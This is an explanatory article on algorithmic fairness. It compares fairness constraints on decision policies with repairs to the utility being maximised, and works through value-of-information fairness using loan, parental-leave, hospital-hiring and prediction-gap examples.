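# Fair automated decisions: constraining the policy or repairing the objective

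## Two places to put a fairness requirement

Algorithmic fairness is the branch of computer science and statistics that studies whether automated decisions treat people worse because of characteristics such as race, sex or parental status. Banks, insurers, employers, schools and courts use statistical models to decide, or help decide, whom to lend to, insure, hire, admit or detain. Researchers call a characteristic a protected attribute if such decisions should not illegitimately depend on it. Most of their proposals constrain the decisions, for instance by requiring equal approval rates across groups. A smaller body of work examines the objective that the decisions serve and changes it if it rewards discrimination. The two approaches are closely related mathematically, but they behave differently when the population changes.

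### A loan decision

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes the usual setup for automated decisions. The inputs X are what the decision-maker knows about a person, such as income and credit history, and they may include the protected attribute S. A model uses the inputs to predict the target variable Y, an outcome not yet known. The policy turns the information into a decision D, often by comparing the prediction with a threshold. To compare policies, the decision-maker also needs a utility, the quantity whose expected value the policy should maximize.

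Suppose ten people apply to a bank for the same loan, five from group A and five from group B. The bank earns 20 if a borrower repays and loses 80 if the borrower defaults. An applicant who repays with probability r therefore brings an expected profit of 20r − 80(1 − r), or 100r − 80.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A: repayment probability | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
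| Group A: expected profit | 18 | 15 | 10 | 5 | −10 |
| Group B: repayment probability | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Group B: expected profit | 14 | 8 | −4 | −8 | −20 |

Profit is positive above r = 0.80, so the best policy approves A1 to A4 and B1 and B2, for a total profit of 70. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) derive such a threshold for any costs and benefits that are the same for everyone. They regard it as a fair policy in its own right because it holds all applicants to the same standard.

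### Conditions on the policy

Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups:

P(D = 1 | S = A) = P(D = 1 | S = B).

The bank's policy fails it, approving 80 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B. The policy also fails the looser "four-fifths rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which requires the lowest selection rate to be at least 80 per cent of the highest, because group B's rate is half of group A's.

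Equalised odds requires equal rates among people with the same true outcome:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, S = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, S = B), for y = 0 and y = 1.

Nobody knows yet which applicants will repay, but their repayment probabilities give expected numbers. By these numbers, the approvals fail both halves of the condition. The bank approves 84 per cent of expected repayers in group A (3.68 of 4.38) and 47 per cent in group B (1.82 of 3.90). Among expected defaulters, it approves 52 per cent in group A (0.32 of 0.62) and 16 per cent in group B (0.18 of 1.10).

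A policy can satisfy one of the two criteria and violate the other. If the bank approved the best three applicants in each group, demographic parity would hold exactly. The bank would approve similar shares of the two groups' expected repayers, at 65 and 66 per cent, but 27 per cent of group A's expected defaulters and 38 per cent of group B's. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) note in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* that a bank with perfect foresight, lending to exactly those who will repay, satisfies equalised odds but violates demographic parity whenever the groups repay at different rates. Demographic parity also depends only on how many applicants the bank approves in each group, not which ones. Approving A1 to A3 together with B3 to B5, the three worst risks in group B, satisfies it as well as any other choice of three from each group.

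Calibration is a condition on the prediction R. Among people with a predicted probability of 30 per cent, 30 per cent have the outcome, in every group:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, S = s) = r, for every r and s.

The example assumes that the bank's probabilities are correct, so they are calibrated. Corbett-Davies and Goel use a weaker version of calibration that requires only the same outcome rate in each group at a given score, and they observe that a score of one minus the true risk would pass. Calibration and equal error rates generally cannot both hold, a conflict that became famous through the risk scores used in American courts.

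Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, introduced, concerns the individual. A person's decision would have had the same distribution had the protected attribute been different:

P(D(S := s) = d | X) = P(D = d | X), for every s and d,

where D(S := s) is the decision that the same person would have received with S set to s. A narrower version, path-specific fairness, applies the requirement only to those causal routes from S to the decision that someone has judged unfair.

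The ten probabilities are not enough to determine whether the bank's policy is counterfactually fair. Suppose income is an input and employers pay members of group B less. B3, who was refused with a repayment probability of 0.76, might have had a higher income as a member of group A, and therefore a probability of 0.84. In that case, the refusal is unfair to B3. The same refusal is fair if group membership influences none of the inputs.

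This dependence on an unobservable causal model has led to a dispute over whether counterfactual fairness differs from demographic parity. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that every counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity, and that any algorithm satisfying demographic parity can be trivially modified to be counterfactually fair. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replies that causal models can match on all observations and all experiments and still imply different counterfactuals. Given any predictor with demographic parity, an adversary can choose a causal model that fits the data and makes the predictor counterfactually unfair. Silva's reply seems decisive as a matter of definition, but it also shows that counterfactual fairness rests on assumptions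 that no amount of data can confirm.

### Why deleting the protected attribute fails

The simplest remedy is to remove S from the inputs, which is called fairness through unawareness. It fails when other inputs predict S. Suppose group A lives north of a river and group B south of it, and the bank knows only each applicant's address. Its best prediction is then the average repayment probability on each side, 0.876 in the north and 0.78 in the south. With the threshold at 0.80, the bank lends to all five members of group A and to nobody in group B, not even B1, who repays with probability 0.94. It would have made the same ten decisions if it had known S instead of the address. The predictions are also calibrated. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this strategy to redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans by neighbourhood.

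Deleting the proxies also is hard because nearly every useful input correlates with some protected attribute. Some of these inputs, such as education in hiring, look like legitimate grounds for a decision, and there is no agreed definition of a proxy for deciding which inputs to delete.

Deleting a protected attribute can also hurt the group it is meant to protect. In Broward County, Florida, Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women with a score of seven on COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, reoffended less than half the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60 per cent of the time. A judge who relied on the sex-blind score would detain some women while releasing men of higher risk. In such a case, using the protected attribute makes the prediction more accurate and arguably fairer.

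### Asking what the utility rewards

In *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (2026), Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters argue that the problem with proxies is the incentive to use them. If knowing S would not help achieve the objective, there is no reason to infer S from an address.

Suppose the bank in the loan example also earns a commission of 10 whenever a borrower later takes out a mortgage with a partner firm, and the partner accepts half of the borrowers from group A but only a tenth of those from group B. The commission adds 5 to the expected value of an applicant from A and 1 to that of an applicant from B. Two applicants who both repay with probability 0.76 are each worth −4 before the commission. With it, the one from A is worth −4 + 5 = 1 and gets the loan, while the one from B is worth −4 + 1 = −3 and does not. The bank profits from learning an applicant's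 group even though it already knows everything relevant about repayment. If S were missing, a model trained to maximise this utility would use the address to infer the group.

The second route is to remove the commission from the utility. An applicant's group then has no bearing on profit once the bank knows the applicant's repayment probability, and nobody needs to look for proxies. Jørgensen and colleagues turn this reasoning into a formal test of whether S would still raise expected utility if one already knew the features that are legitimate grounds for the decision.

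This route requires a moral judgement about what those legitimate grounds are, and it does not guarantee any particular approval rates. Without the commission, the bank again approves four applicants in group A and two in group B. Someone who finds that gap itself unjust has to change the utility further, and the constraint determines by how much.

### One optimisation in two forms

Every constraint on the policy changes the utility in a crude sense, because, as Jørgensen and colleagues remark, forbidding a policy amounts to giving it a utility of minus infinity. Constraints that are linear in the policy can be translated into a more informative change in the utility.

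Let the bank approve each applicant with some probability between 0 and 1. Total expected profit is then a linear function of these ten probabilities, and so is the difference between the groups' approval rates. To maximise profit under demographic parity, attach a Lagrange multiplier λ to the constraint and form

L = total profit + λ × (approval rate in B − approval rate in A).

If group A has m applicants and group B has n, approving one more member of B raises that group's rate by 1/n, and approving one more member of A raises the other rate by 1/m. So L is simply a total over approved applicants, in which each counts for

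- 100r − 80 + λ/n, if the applicant belongs to B;
- 100r − 80 − λ/m, if the applicant belongs to A.

For a given λ, the policy that maximises L approves everyone whose adjusted value is positive. Because the problem is linear, for some λ the best policy under parity also maximises L, which is the original utility with a bonus for approving people in one group and a penalty for approving people in the other.

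In the example m = n = 5, so the bonus and the charge are equal, with b = λ/5. Among the policies that satisfy parity, approving three applicants in each group earns the most profit, 61, compared with 55 for two in each and 58 for four in each. To get three approvals in each group, the charge must keep A3 approved (b at most 10) and exclude A4 (b at least 5), while the bonus must admit B3 (b at least 4) and exclude B4 (b at most 8). Any b between 5 and 8 meets all four conditions. With b = 6, the repayment thresholds are 0.86 for group A and 0.74 for group B. A range of values works only because there are so few applicants. In a large population with no gaps between neighbouring probabilities, the range would shrink to a single value.

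If the bank could make exactly six loans, only the ranking of applicants would matter, and the charge and the bonus would combine into a single bonus for group B. Any bonus between 9 and 18 would then result in three loans for each group.

Parity costs the bank 9 here. Approving B3 loses 4 and halves the gap in approval rates, and refusing A4 loses another 5 and closes it. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) prove in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* that, in general, each further reduction of the same size in the disparity loses at least as much as the one before. They also show that the most accurate policy under demographic parity or equalised odds uses a separate threshold for each group. Menon and Williamson (2017) had earlier connected such fairness measures to errors with unequal costs in *The cost of fairness in classification*.

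Agarwal and colleagues turn the translation into a training method. Their algorithm raises the penalty on the constraint that the current model violates most, retrains the model with the new penalties, and averages the models over many rounds. The algorithm therefore sets the penalties, whereas a designer who modifies the utility directly has to choose them. The adjustments, weighted by group size, sum to zero, so a group that makes up a tenth of the population receives an adjustment per person nine times as large as the rest. Equalised odds requires one adjustment for each combination of group and outcome. The method can't handle calibration, because calibration conditions on the model's own output, which makes the constraint nonlinear. On four data sets, covering income, reoffending, bar examinations and occupations, most of the methods they compared removed much of the disparity with little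 loss of accuracy. The relative loss was largest on the occupational data, which came from a Dutch census. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) extends this approach to decisions with more than two options.

The equivalence has two weak points, and one is ties between approving and refusing an applicant. Without B5, group B in the example has four members and group A has five. The bank can then equalise the approval rates only if it approves everyone, refuses everyone, or decides some cases at random. The best policy approves A1 to A3 and B1 to B3 with certainty and A4 with probability 3/4, which makes both rates 75 per cent. The multiplier that supports this policy gives A4 an adjusted value of zero. A bank maximising the modified utility would therefore be indifferent about A4 and could refuse the loan every time, so maximising that utility no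 longer guarantees parity.

The argument's other weak point, its reliance on linearity, matters more in practice. The bank obtained linearity by allowing approval with any probability, but training a neural network offers no such guarantee. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, give the counterexample of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε, with ε between 0 and 1. The solution lies strictly inside the interval. Minimising cos x + c sin x instead gives an answer at one of the ends for every c, so no fixed penalty weight recovers the constrained solution. With c below 1 the answer breaks the constraint, and with c above 1 it satisfies the constraint but makes cos x larger than necessary.

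### When the population changes

Even when a constraint and a modified utility produce the same decisions today, they fix different things. A constraint fixes the relation between approval rates, and the population then determines the trade-off between fairness and the original utility. A modified utility sets that trade-off directly, so the approval rates depend on the population.

Suppose the bank adopts one of the two forms, setting b = 6 if it chooses the modified utility. A year later, every repayment probability in group B has either fallen by five percentage points, perhaps because a large employer has closed, or risen by five. The probabilities in group A have not changed.

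| | Group B as before | 5 points lower | 5 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity constraint: approvals in A and B | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 |
| Parity constraint: adjustment b that supports it | 5 to 8 | 9 to 10 | 3 to 5 |
| Parity constraint: profit given up | 9 | 14 | 3 |
| Fixed b = 6: approvals in A and B | 3 and 3 | 3 and 2 | 3 and 4 |
| Fixed b = 6: profit given up | 9 | 5 | 8 |

In the bad year, the constraint keeps the approval rates equal by requiring the bank to lend to B3 at an expected loss of 9. Under the fixed adjustment, the bank accepts an expected loss of at most 6 on a loan to group B, so it rejects B3 and the approval rates differ by twenty points. In the good year, the fixed adjustment is larger than needed to equalize the rates, and group B ends up with the higher one.

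Which behaviour is better depends on the reason for the adjustment. If equal rates are a legal or moral requirement, a utility that produces them only in the year it was designed is a poor way to meet it. Ramirez and colleagues add that constraints improve accountability, because outsiders can check a stated limit on a fairness gap, whereas lowering a penalty coefficient also relaxes the requirement but can be mistaken for routine tuning. They accept penalties when the quantity is a preference to be weighed against others. If the adjustment expresses how much a loan to group B is worth to the lender or to society, there is no obvious reason why that value should double because an employer has closed.

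Economists know this choice from environmental and industrial regulation, where Martin Weitzman compared setting a price with setting a quantity in 1974. Çelebi and Flynn (2024), in *Adaptive Priority Mechanisms*, carry the comparison over to admissions. A school must choose between a fixed score bonus for minority applicants and a fixed number of reserved places before it knows how the groups will score. It values total scores plus γ(x − βx²/2), where x is the number of minority students admitted, γ the strength of its preference for admitting them, and β its aversion to risk over that number. In their model the expected advantage of the bonus over the quota is

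(κ/2)(1 − κγβ) Var(ω),

where κ is the size of the minority group and ω the uncertain score of the majority. The bonus admits more minority students in years when they do relatively well, as the fixed adjustment in the table does with borrowers. The quota guarantees their number. With β small the first effect dominates, and with β large the second does. More uncertainty enlarges whichever advantage exists and never reverses it.

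Çelebi and Flynn show that, outside the extreme cases, the school does better with a bonus that shrinks as it admits more minority students than with either a fixed bonus or a quota. In their model, the bonus is γ(1 − βy) for an applicant when y others from the group have places. It depends only on the school's preferences, whereas the best fixed bonus and the best quota depend on a forecast of the applicant pool. Using admissions data from Chicago's selective public high schools for 2013 to 2017, they estimate that the sliding bonus would recover 37.5 per cent of the loss that the school system, judged by its own preferences, suffers from failing to admit a diverse class. They inferred those preferences from the reserve policy that the system was already running, so the estimate is reliable only if that policy reflected what the system wanted.

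## Hiring: testing and repairing a utility that rewards discrimination

An employer that pursues a neutral-sounding objective can disadvantage a group without deciding to, unlike a school that chooses to favour minority applicants by giving them a bonus. Jørgensen and colleagues begin with an employer who wants as many satisfied customers as possible. The number of customers a new employee satisfies depends on the quality of their work, Q, and the hours they work, W. Employees who take parental leave work fewer hours. The utility is U = D·Q·W, where D = 1 if the employer hires the applicant. The protected attribute S is whether the applicant will take leave.

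Suppose employees work an average of 1,600 hours in their first year if they take no leave and 1,200 if they do, and half of applicants at every level of ability will take leave. The employer has one vacancy and two applicants. One would satisfy 1.0 customers per hour and take no leave, for a total of 1,600 customers. The other would satisfy 1.2 per hour but take leave, for a total of 1,440, so the employer satisfies more customers by hiring the less able applicant.

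### Why causal constraints miss the problem

The employer doesn't know who will take leave, but the application may contain hints, such as the applicant's age, and a model trained on past employees would pick them up. Leave comes after the application and can't affect it, so the same person with a different leave status would have submitted the same documents and received the same decision. Every policy based on the application therefore satisfies counterfactual fairness, including one that rejects anyone who seems likely to take leave. Path-specific fairness fails in the same way, because no causal path leads from leave to the decision. Demographic parity would detect a gap in hiring rates but, as with the bank's loans, it would not affect whom the employer hires within each group.

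European law gives some support to the view that leave should not count. The EU's 2019 work-life balance directive requires member states to prohibit less favourable treatment of workers because they have applied for or taken parental leave. Jørgensen and colleagues cite this rule, but the directive covers people with an employment contract or relationship, so it does not plainly protect applicants. Sex discrimination law does cover recruitment. The relevant article of the equal treatment directive, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 14 Prohibition of discrimination* (2006), applies to selection criteria and recruitment conditions. In a ruling summarised in *Case C-177/88 Dekker*, the European Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, and that the employer's financial loss cannot justify it. The court refused to count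 that loss, though it did not deny that the employer would suffer it, which is close to what Jørgensen and colleagues propose to do with a utility.

### Value of information

In 1966, Ronald Howard defined the value of information to help decision-makers work out whether a fact was worth paying for. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use the same quantity in *Agent Incentives* to predict what a system trained to maximise an objective will have reason to find out.

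A variable S has value of information relative to other inputs M if the best policy that sees both earns strictly more than the best policy that sees only M:

max E[U], deciding on M and S > max E[U], deciding on M alone.

Suppose both applicants for the single vacancy would satisfy 1.0 customers per hour, and each has a 50% chance of taking leave. An employer who knows only their quality may as well choose at random, and expects 1,400 satisfied customers. An employer who also knows who will take leave gets 1,600 with probability three quarters, and 1,200 when both applicants will take it, for an average of 1,500. Knowing about leave is therefore worth 100 customers. It has this value because places are scarce. If places were unlimited and hiring cost nothing, the employer would hire both applicants and have no use for the information.

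The essential features F are those someone has judged legitimate grounds for the decision, in this case quality of work. A utility is VoI-fair with respect to F if S has no value of information once F is known. The employer's utility is not VoI-fair, because information about leave is worth 100 customers to someone who already knows the quality of both applicants.

S can be useful to an employer in two ways. It can be evidence about an essential feature that the employer can't observe when hiring, such as the quality of someone's work, or it can affect the utility directly. The definition of fairness separates these uses by imagining that the employer knows the essential features. S is then no longer useful as evidence, so any value it still has must come from what the utility rewards.

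A VoI-fair policy is the best policy under a VoI-fair utility given the available inputs, and each input it uses must also have value of information relative to the others it uses. Without this second condition, an employer who was indifferent between two groups could hire from only one of them and still maximise utility. The policy may use S if S helps to estimate an essential feature, for instance by correcting grades that understate one group's ability.

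### Reading the answer from a graph

We can sometimes show that a utility is VoI-fair without any numbers, using a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The method relies on d-separation, a rule for deciding whether learning the value of one variable can tell us anything about another when some variables are already known. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) explains the rule by tracing paths between the two variables. A path can follow arrows in either direction, but we have to check which way the arrows point at each variable in between.

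One of their examples is a system that recommends how many calories someone should eat. The person's physical activity influences the step count on a fitness tracker, and an app estimates the distance walked from the step count. The estimated distance is informative about activity when the step count is unknown. Once the step count is known, the estimate adds nothing, because it was computed from that count. Knowing the middle variable closes the path between the other two, and the same happens when the middle variable is their common cause.

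The reverse is true of a common effect, where the path is closed until we know the effect or something it causes. For example, a burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm. Burglaries and earthquakes are otherwise unrelated, but if the alarm has gone off, hearing about an earthquake makes a burglary less likely. Two variables are d-separated if every path between them is closed, and they are then statistically independent given what is known.

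To test a utility, Jørgensen and colleagues redraw the diagram so that the decision depends only on the essential features. If S is d-separated from U given those features, the utility is VoI-fair. In the parental-leave example, the utility fails this test because an open path runs from leave through hours to satisfied customers. If the employer counted only quality, there would be no arrow from hours to the utility, and so no open path. A utility is VoI-fair whenever it depends only on the essential features and the decision.

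The graphical test is sufficient but not necessary, because S can lack value of information even when a path is open. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2021 that if a path is open, S has value of information in at least one model with the same diagram. In a given model, however, influences along two open paths may cancel, or S may change the utility by too little to alter any decision. Someone with data can check directly whether a policy based on F and S achieves higher utility than one based on F alone, as Jørgensen and colleagues do with pretrial risk scores.

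### Repairing the parental-leave utility

Jørgensen and colleagues suggest replacing hours worked with hours worked relative to what is normal for someone with the same leave status:

Ũ = D·Q·(W − E[W | S]).

An employee who takes leave and works 1,250 hours now counts as 50 hours above the norm, and one who works 1,550 hours without leave counts as 50 below it. Leave no longer predicts whether the bracket is positive or negative, so it has no value of information once quality is known. The graphical test would not have certified this utility, because leave influences it both through hours and through the term E[W | S], even though the two influences cancel on average.

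The repair removes the employer's reason to avoid people who take leave, but it also removes the reason to prefer good workers. In the example, hours depend only on leave and chance, so the expected value of the bracket is zero for everyone. The applicant who satisfies 1.0 customers per hour is worth 1.0 × (1,600 − 1,600) = 0, and the one who satisfies 1.2 is worth 1.2 × (1,200 − 1,200) = 0. Every policy therefore has an expected utility of zero, even one that rejects everybody likely to take leave. The condition on useless inputs rules that policy out, but it also rules out every other policy that uses the application.

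Adding the overall average back solves this:

D·Q·(W − E[W | S] + E[W]).

Since half of the applicants take leave, E[W] is 1,400. The two applicants are now worth 1,400 and 1,680, and the employer prefers the better one. Leave still has no value of information. Adding back 1,600 instead, the hours of someone without leave, would give the same ranking. But if an employee must satisfy 1,500 customers to cover the salary, an applicant with a quality of 1.0 is worth hiring with 1,600 and not with 1,400. VoI-fairness does not determine which number to use, because with either one the employer treats people alike whether or not they take leave.

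### Performance reviews with a built-in bias

Jørgensen and colleagues' second hiring example is closer to how employers evaluate staff. A hospital has two measurements of each applicant, an objective score for medical qualifications, M′, and a score for how much the interviewers like the applicant, N′. A year after hiring someone, it will know the recovery rate of the employee's patients, M, and the evaluation by the employee's coworkers, N. The annual performance review combines M and N, and the hospital wants to hire people who will get good reviews. Applicants belong to two equally large groups, S = 1 and S = −1, and interviewers and coworkers share a bias in favour of the first. The only essential feature is the recovery rate.

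One of their simulations uses these equations, in which each ε is an independent random term with mean 0 and variance 1:

- M′ = 2S + ε
- N′ = S + ε
- M = 4M′ + ε
- N = 3N′ + ε
- U = 5N + 6M for an applicant whom the hospital hires, and 0 otherwise.

To find the correction, suppose that an applicant's recovery rate M is already known and ask what S adds. The interviewers' score is higher by S on average, the colleagues' evaluation is three times the interviewers' score, and the review counts it five times. The expected review is therefore 15S + 6M. Two people whose patients recover equally well differ by 30 points because of their group. Subtracting the unwanted term gives

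Ũ = 5N + 6M − 15S,

for which the expected value given M and S is 6M. Group membership has no further value, and the utility is VoI-fair.

At the time of hiring, the hospital sees only M′, N′ and S. The best policy under the original utility hires whenever 24M′ + 15N′ ≥ 0. Under the repaired utility, the condition becomes 24M′ + 15(N′ − S) ≥ 0, so the hospital compares each applicant's interview score with the average for their group. Take an applicant from the disadvantaged group with M′ = 0.4 and N′ = −0.8. Her original total is −2.4, so the hospital rejects her. But her interview score is 0.2 above her group's average of −1, so her repaired total is 12.6 and the hospital hires her. An applicant from the favoured group with M′ = −0.2 and N′ = 0.6 has an original total of 4.2 and a repaired total of −10.8, so the hospital hires him under the original utility and rejects him under the repaired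 one.

Jørgensen et al. point out that even a hospital that could predict every review perfectly would make unfair decisions, because the reviews themselves are biased. The repair is possible because the bias is an explicit term in a formula and can be subtracted, whereas a committee that shares the reviewers' preferences has no such term to remove.

### The closest fair utility

Many utilities are VoI-fair, and Jørgensen and colleagues propose choosing the one closest to the original, which they call the corresponding VoI-fair utility. They measure the distance between two utilities as the expected squared difference under the policy that makes it largest. For the hospital, that policy is to hire everyone, because both utilities are zero for people it does not hire.

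If the new utility must be a weighted sum of S, N and M, it is 5N + 7.48M − 15S. The correction for group membership is unchanged, but the weight on the recovery rate rises from 6 to 7.48. The increase is cov(N, M) × 5 / var(M) = 24 × 5 / 81 ≈ 1.48. The equations above also determine how many people the hospital would hire from each group.

| Utility | Weight on S | Weight on N | Weight on M | Hired, S = 1 | Hired, S = −1 |
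|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 5 | 6 | 98.7% | 1.3% |
| Bias subtracted | −15 | 5 | 6 | 95.5% | 4.5% |
| Closest fair utility | −15 | 5 | 7.48 | 96.3% | 3.7% |

The hiring rates remain very unequal because the groups differ greatly in medical qualifications in this simulation, and VoI-fairness treats that difference as legitimate.

The new utility gives recovery extra weight because this makes it more like the original review, which is already known to be biased. Subtracting 15S takes 30 points from the favoured group. That group's recovery rates are 16 points better on average, so the extra weight of 1.48 per point returns about 24 of the 30. The utility still passes the test because people with equal recovery rates receive equal treatment, but a hospital that distrusts its old reviews might prefer the simpler correction.

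Closeness to the original utility is more helpful in the parental-leave example. Among utilities that give the same expected value to people of equal quality whether or not they take leave, the closest to the original is the version with average hours added back. Choosing the closest utility therefore avoids the indifference that the published repair produces.

A real hospital would have to estimate the bias from its records, which contain reviews only of the people it hired. In the simulation, the hospital had hired each applicant with a probability that rose with M′ and N′ but never fell below 10 per cent. Jørgensen and colleagues resampled the records of those hired to resemble a population in which everyone was hired. They then searched for the closest utility while increasing the penalty on any remaining effect of S until that effect almost vanished. Over 1,000 runs with 10,000 applicants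 each, the estimated weight on S averaged −14.98, with 90 per cent of estimates between −16.98 and −13.03. In a second simulation with a stronger bias, the estimates averaged −47.99, against a true value of −48.

These results show that the calculation works when its assumptions hold, but a hospital that never hires applicants with low interview scores has no records from which to reconstruct their reviews. The procedure also treats as bias any difference between the groups' evaluations that recovery rates do not explain. If one group really did work better with colleagues, the correction would remove that difference too, unless the hospital had named teamwork as an essential feature and found an unbiased way to measure it. The test can also miss unfairness, because it takes the essential features as given. If managers assigned sicker patients to one group of doctors, those doctors would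 have worse recovery rates through no fault of their own, and the test would not detect it.

### Comparison with path-specific fairness

Path-specific fairness might seem to suit the hospital, because it lets us count the direct path from S to the decision and the path through the interviewers' score as unfair, while allowing the path through medical qualifications. The repaired policy satisfies this constraint under the equations above. If a member of the favoured group had belonged to the other group, the interviewers' score and S would both have been exactly 2 lower, so N′ − S and the decision would not have changed.

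That agreement depends on the assumption that group membership shifts everybody's interview score by exactly the same amount, which Jørgensen and colleagues call "arguably unrealistic". They consider a variant in which interviewers favour neither group on average, but an applicant's luck in the interview would have been different had they belonged to the other group. Since there is no systematic bias, the original utility is VoI-fair and needs no repair. The policy that maximises it still violates the path-specific constraint, because some applicants would have received a different decision as members of the other group. Results by Nilforoshan and colleagues, proved for discrete variables, suggest that the hospital could satisfy the constraint only by ignoring the interview, even though it provides useful information.

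A weaker version of the constraint compares hiring rates under the two settings of S without following individuals. The repaired policy satisfies it too, but so can a policy that needs repair. Suppose S doesn't cause the interviewers' reaction, but both have a common cause, such as the neighbourhood where the applicant grew up. Then no causal path leads from S to the interview score, so the original policy passes, although it favours the same people by the same amount as before. The value of information doesn't change, because the statistical relations between the variables are the same in both cases.

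Like counterfactual fairness, path-specific judgements therefore depend on a causal model that data may not be able to confirm. *Causal Humility* (2026) treats this dependence as a drawback that comes with asking how a disparity arises, a question that purely statistical criteria do not address. VoI-fairness avoids questions about what a person would have been like with a different race or sex, but it still involves a causal question, because the hospital has to know how the people it rejected would have performed.

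Decisions can also respond to S even when S has no value of information. Everitt and colleagues describe a university that predicts applicants' grades from the high school they attended. In their example, race influences which school someone attends but has no other bearing on grades, so it adds nothing to the prediction once the school is known. The best prediction still responds to race, because an applicant might have gone to a different school had they been of another race. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the school is a legitimate ground for the decision.

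The two approaches disagree most sharply when the hospital cannot observe M′. If the direct path and the interview path are both declared unfair, the path-specific constraint forbids using S to guess an applicant's qualifications. A VoI-fair policy uses S both to make that guess and to correct the interview score, which Jørgensen and colleagues find "the intuitively right thing to do". With the coefficients of their simulation, the VoI-fair policy would hire an applicant when 15(N′ − S) + 48S ≥ 0. It would accept more than 99.9 per cent of the favoured group and less than 0.1 per cent of the other. A policy that relied on N′ − S alone would satisfy the path-specific constraint and hire half of each group.

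The coefficients make this case extreme, but milder ones would leave the same problem. The policy marks down a well-qualified applicant from the disadvantaged group because of the group's average, and she has no way to prove that she is an exception. If S is sex, this looks like the direct discrimination in selection criteria that European law forbids. VoI-fairness prohibits rewarding group membership for its own sake, but it permits using group membership as evidence about something relevant. Many people also object to this practice, known as statistical discrimination.

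### What a VoI-fair utility can still get wrong

Most of the moral judgment lies in choosing which features are essential. If an employer declared hours worked essential, along with quality, the utility D·Q·W would depend only on essential features. It would pass the test without repair, and the employer would go on avoiding applicants who might take leave. The test can't determine whether hours are legitimate grounds. The law offers some guidance in this case, but in others the designer has to decide.

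Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate the choice with a job that requires physical strength, for which the employer knows only the length of each applicant's hair. Both strength and hair length are related to S. If strength is essential, the VoI-fair policy hires people whose hair length suggests strength. With both relations set to 1 in their model, the employer hires 84 per cent of one group and 16 per cent of the other, and an applicant could change the result by cutting their hair. If strength is not essential, the utility subtracts each group's average strength. Hair length then has no value, and the employer must treat everyone the same. They suggest that someone who finds the first policy unacceptable may not really regard strength as essential.

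A utility can also be VoI-fair but useless or perverse. A constant utility is always VoI-fair, since no information can improve any decision. Jørgensen and colleagues address this by looking for the VoI-fair utility closest to the original, but that does not help if the original is bad. A hospital that preferred doctors with worse medical results would have a VoI-fair utility as long as it was equally perverse towards both groups. They reply that the hospital should reconsider what it wanted in the first place. That is reasonable, but it means that testing for VoI-fairness detects only one defect in an objective, and the rest of the objective must already be sound.

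For these reasons they regard VoI-fairness as necessary but not sufficient for a policy to be intuitively fair. They know of no intuitively fair policy that violates the criterion. They also say that whenever the criterion recommends an unfair policy, no fair policy is possible with the available data. If so, the remedy is to collect better data.

A variation on the parental-leave example casts doubt on that claim. Suppose hiring someone costs as much as 1,000 satisfied customers are worth, and workers have a quality of either 1.0 (good) or 0.5 (poor).

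| Net value of hiring | No leave | Leave |
|---|---|---|
| Good worker | 600 | 200 |
| Poor worker | −200 | −400 |
| Even chance of either | 200 | −100 |

An employer who knew each worker's quality would hire every good worker and no poor one, whether or not they would take leave. Leave therefore has no value of information given quality, so the original utility counts as VoI-fair without repair. Now suppose an application shows whether someone will take leave, but the person is equally likely to be a good or a poor worker. The employer hires those who will not take leave and rejects those who will, although leave is no evidence about quality. Hiring all of these applicants would be fair and would still bring an average gain of 50.

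The definition is flawed because it counts an effect of S only if that effect would change a decision made with full knowledge of the essential features. A smaller effect may still change a decision made under uncertainty. The example works only if quality comes in coarse steps. If some workers had a quality of 0.7, whether they were worth hiring would depend on leave, and the utility would fail the definition. A stricter condition fixes this flaw by requiring each decision to have the same expected value for every S once the essential features are known. Any utility that passes the graphical test meets this condition, as do the leave-adjusted utility and the two repaired versions of the hospital's utility.

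### Fair labels, unfair predictions

Even a sound objective can lead to unfair decisions if the training procedure distorts it. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, used the same analysis of incentives to find out when this happens. They compare the gap between groups in a model's predictions with the gap in the outcomes it learned from, the labels. If the predictions have the larger gap, the model has introduced unfairness:

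introduced gap = |average prediction gap| − |average label gap|.

In the hiring example, a model predicts whether applicants will pass a test from their degree, which is either mathematics or statistics. Mathematicians pass 51 per cent of the time and statisticians 49 per cent. Four fifths of the men studied mathematics and four fifths of the women studied statistics, so the men's pass rate is only 1.2 percentage points higher. If training rewards accurate probabilities, for instance by penalising squared errors, the model predicts 0.51 for mathematicians and 0.49 for statisticians, and the gap between men's and women's average predictions is also 1.2 points. If training counts only right and wrong answers, the model does best by predicting that all mathematicians pass and all statisticians fail. The gap then grows to 60 points, although only the loss function has changed.

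A better loss function is not always enough. In another example, men and women have equal musical aptitude and do equally well in the final test of a music course. The model predicts the final result from an entrance test that 100 per cent of talented men pass but only 90 per cent of talented women. Even with squared error as the loss, the average prediction is 4 points lower for women than for men, although the labels have no gap. The model has no way to distinguish failures caused by low aptitude from failures caused by the entrance test's bias.

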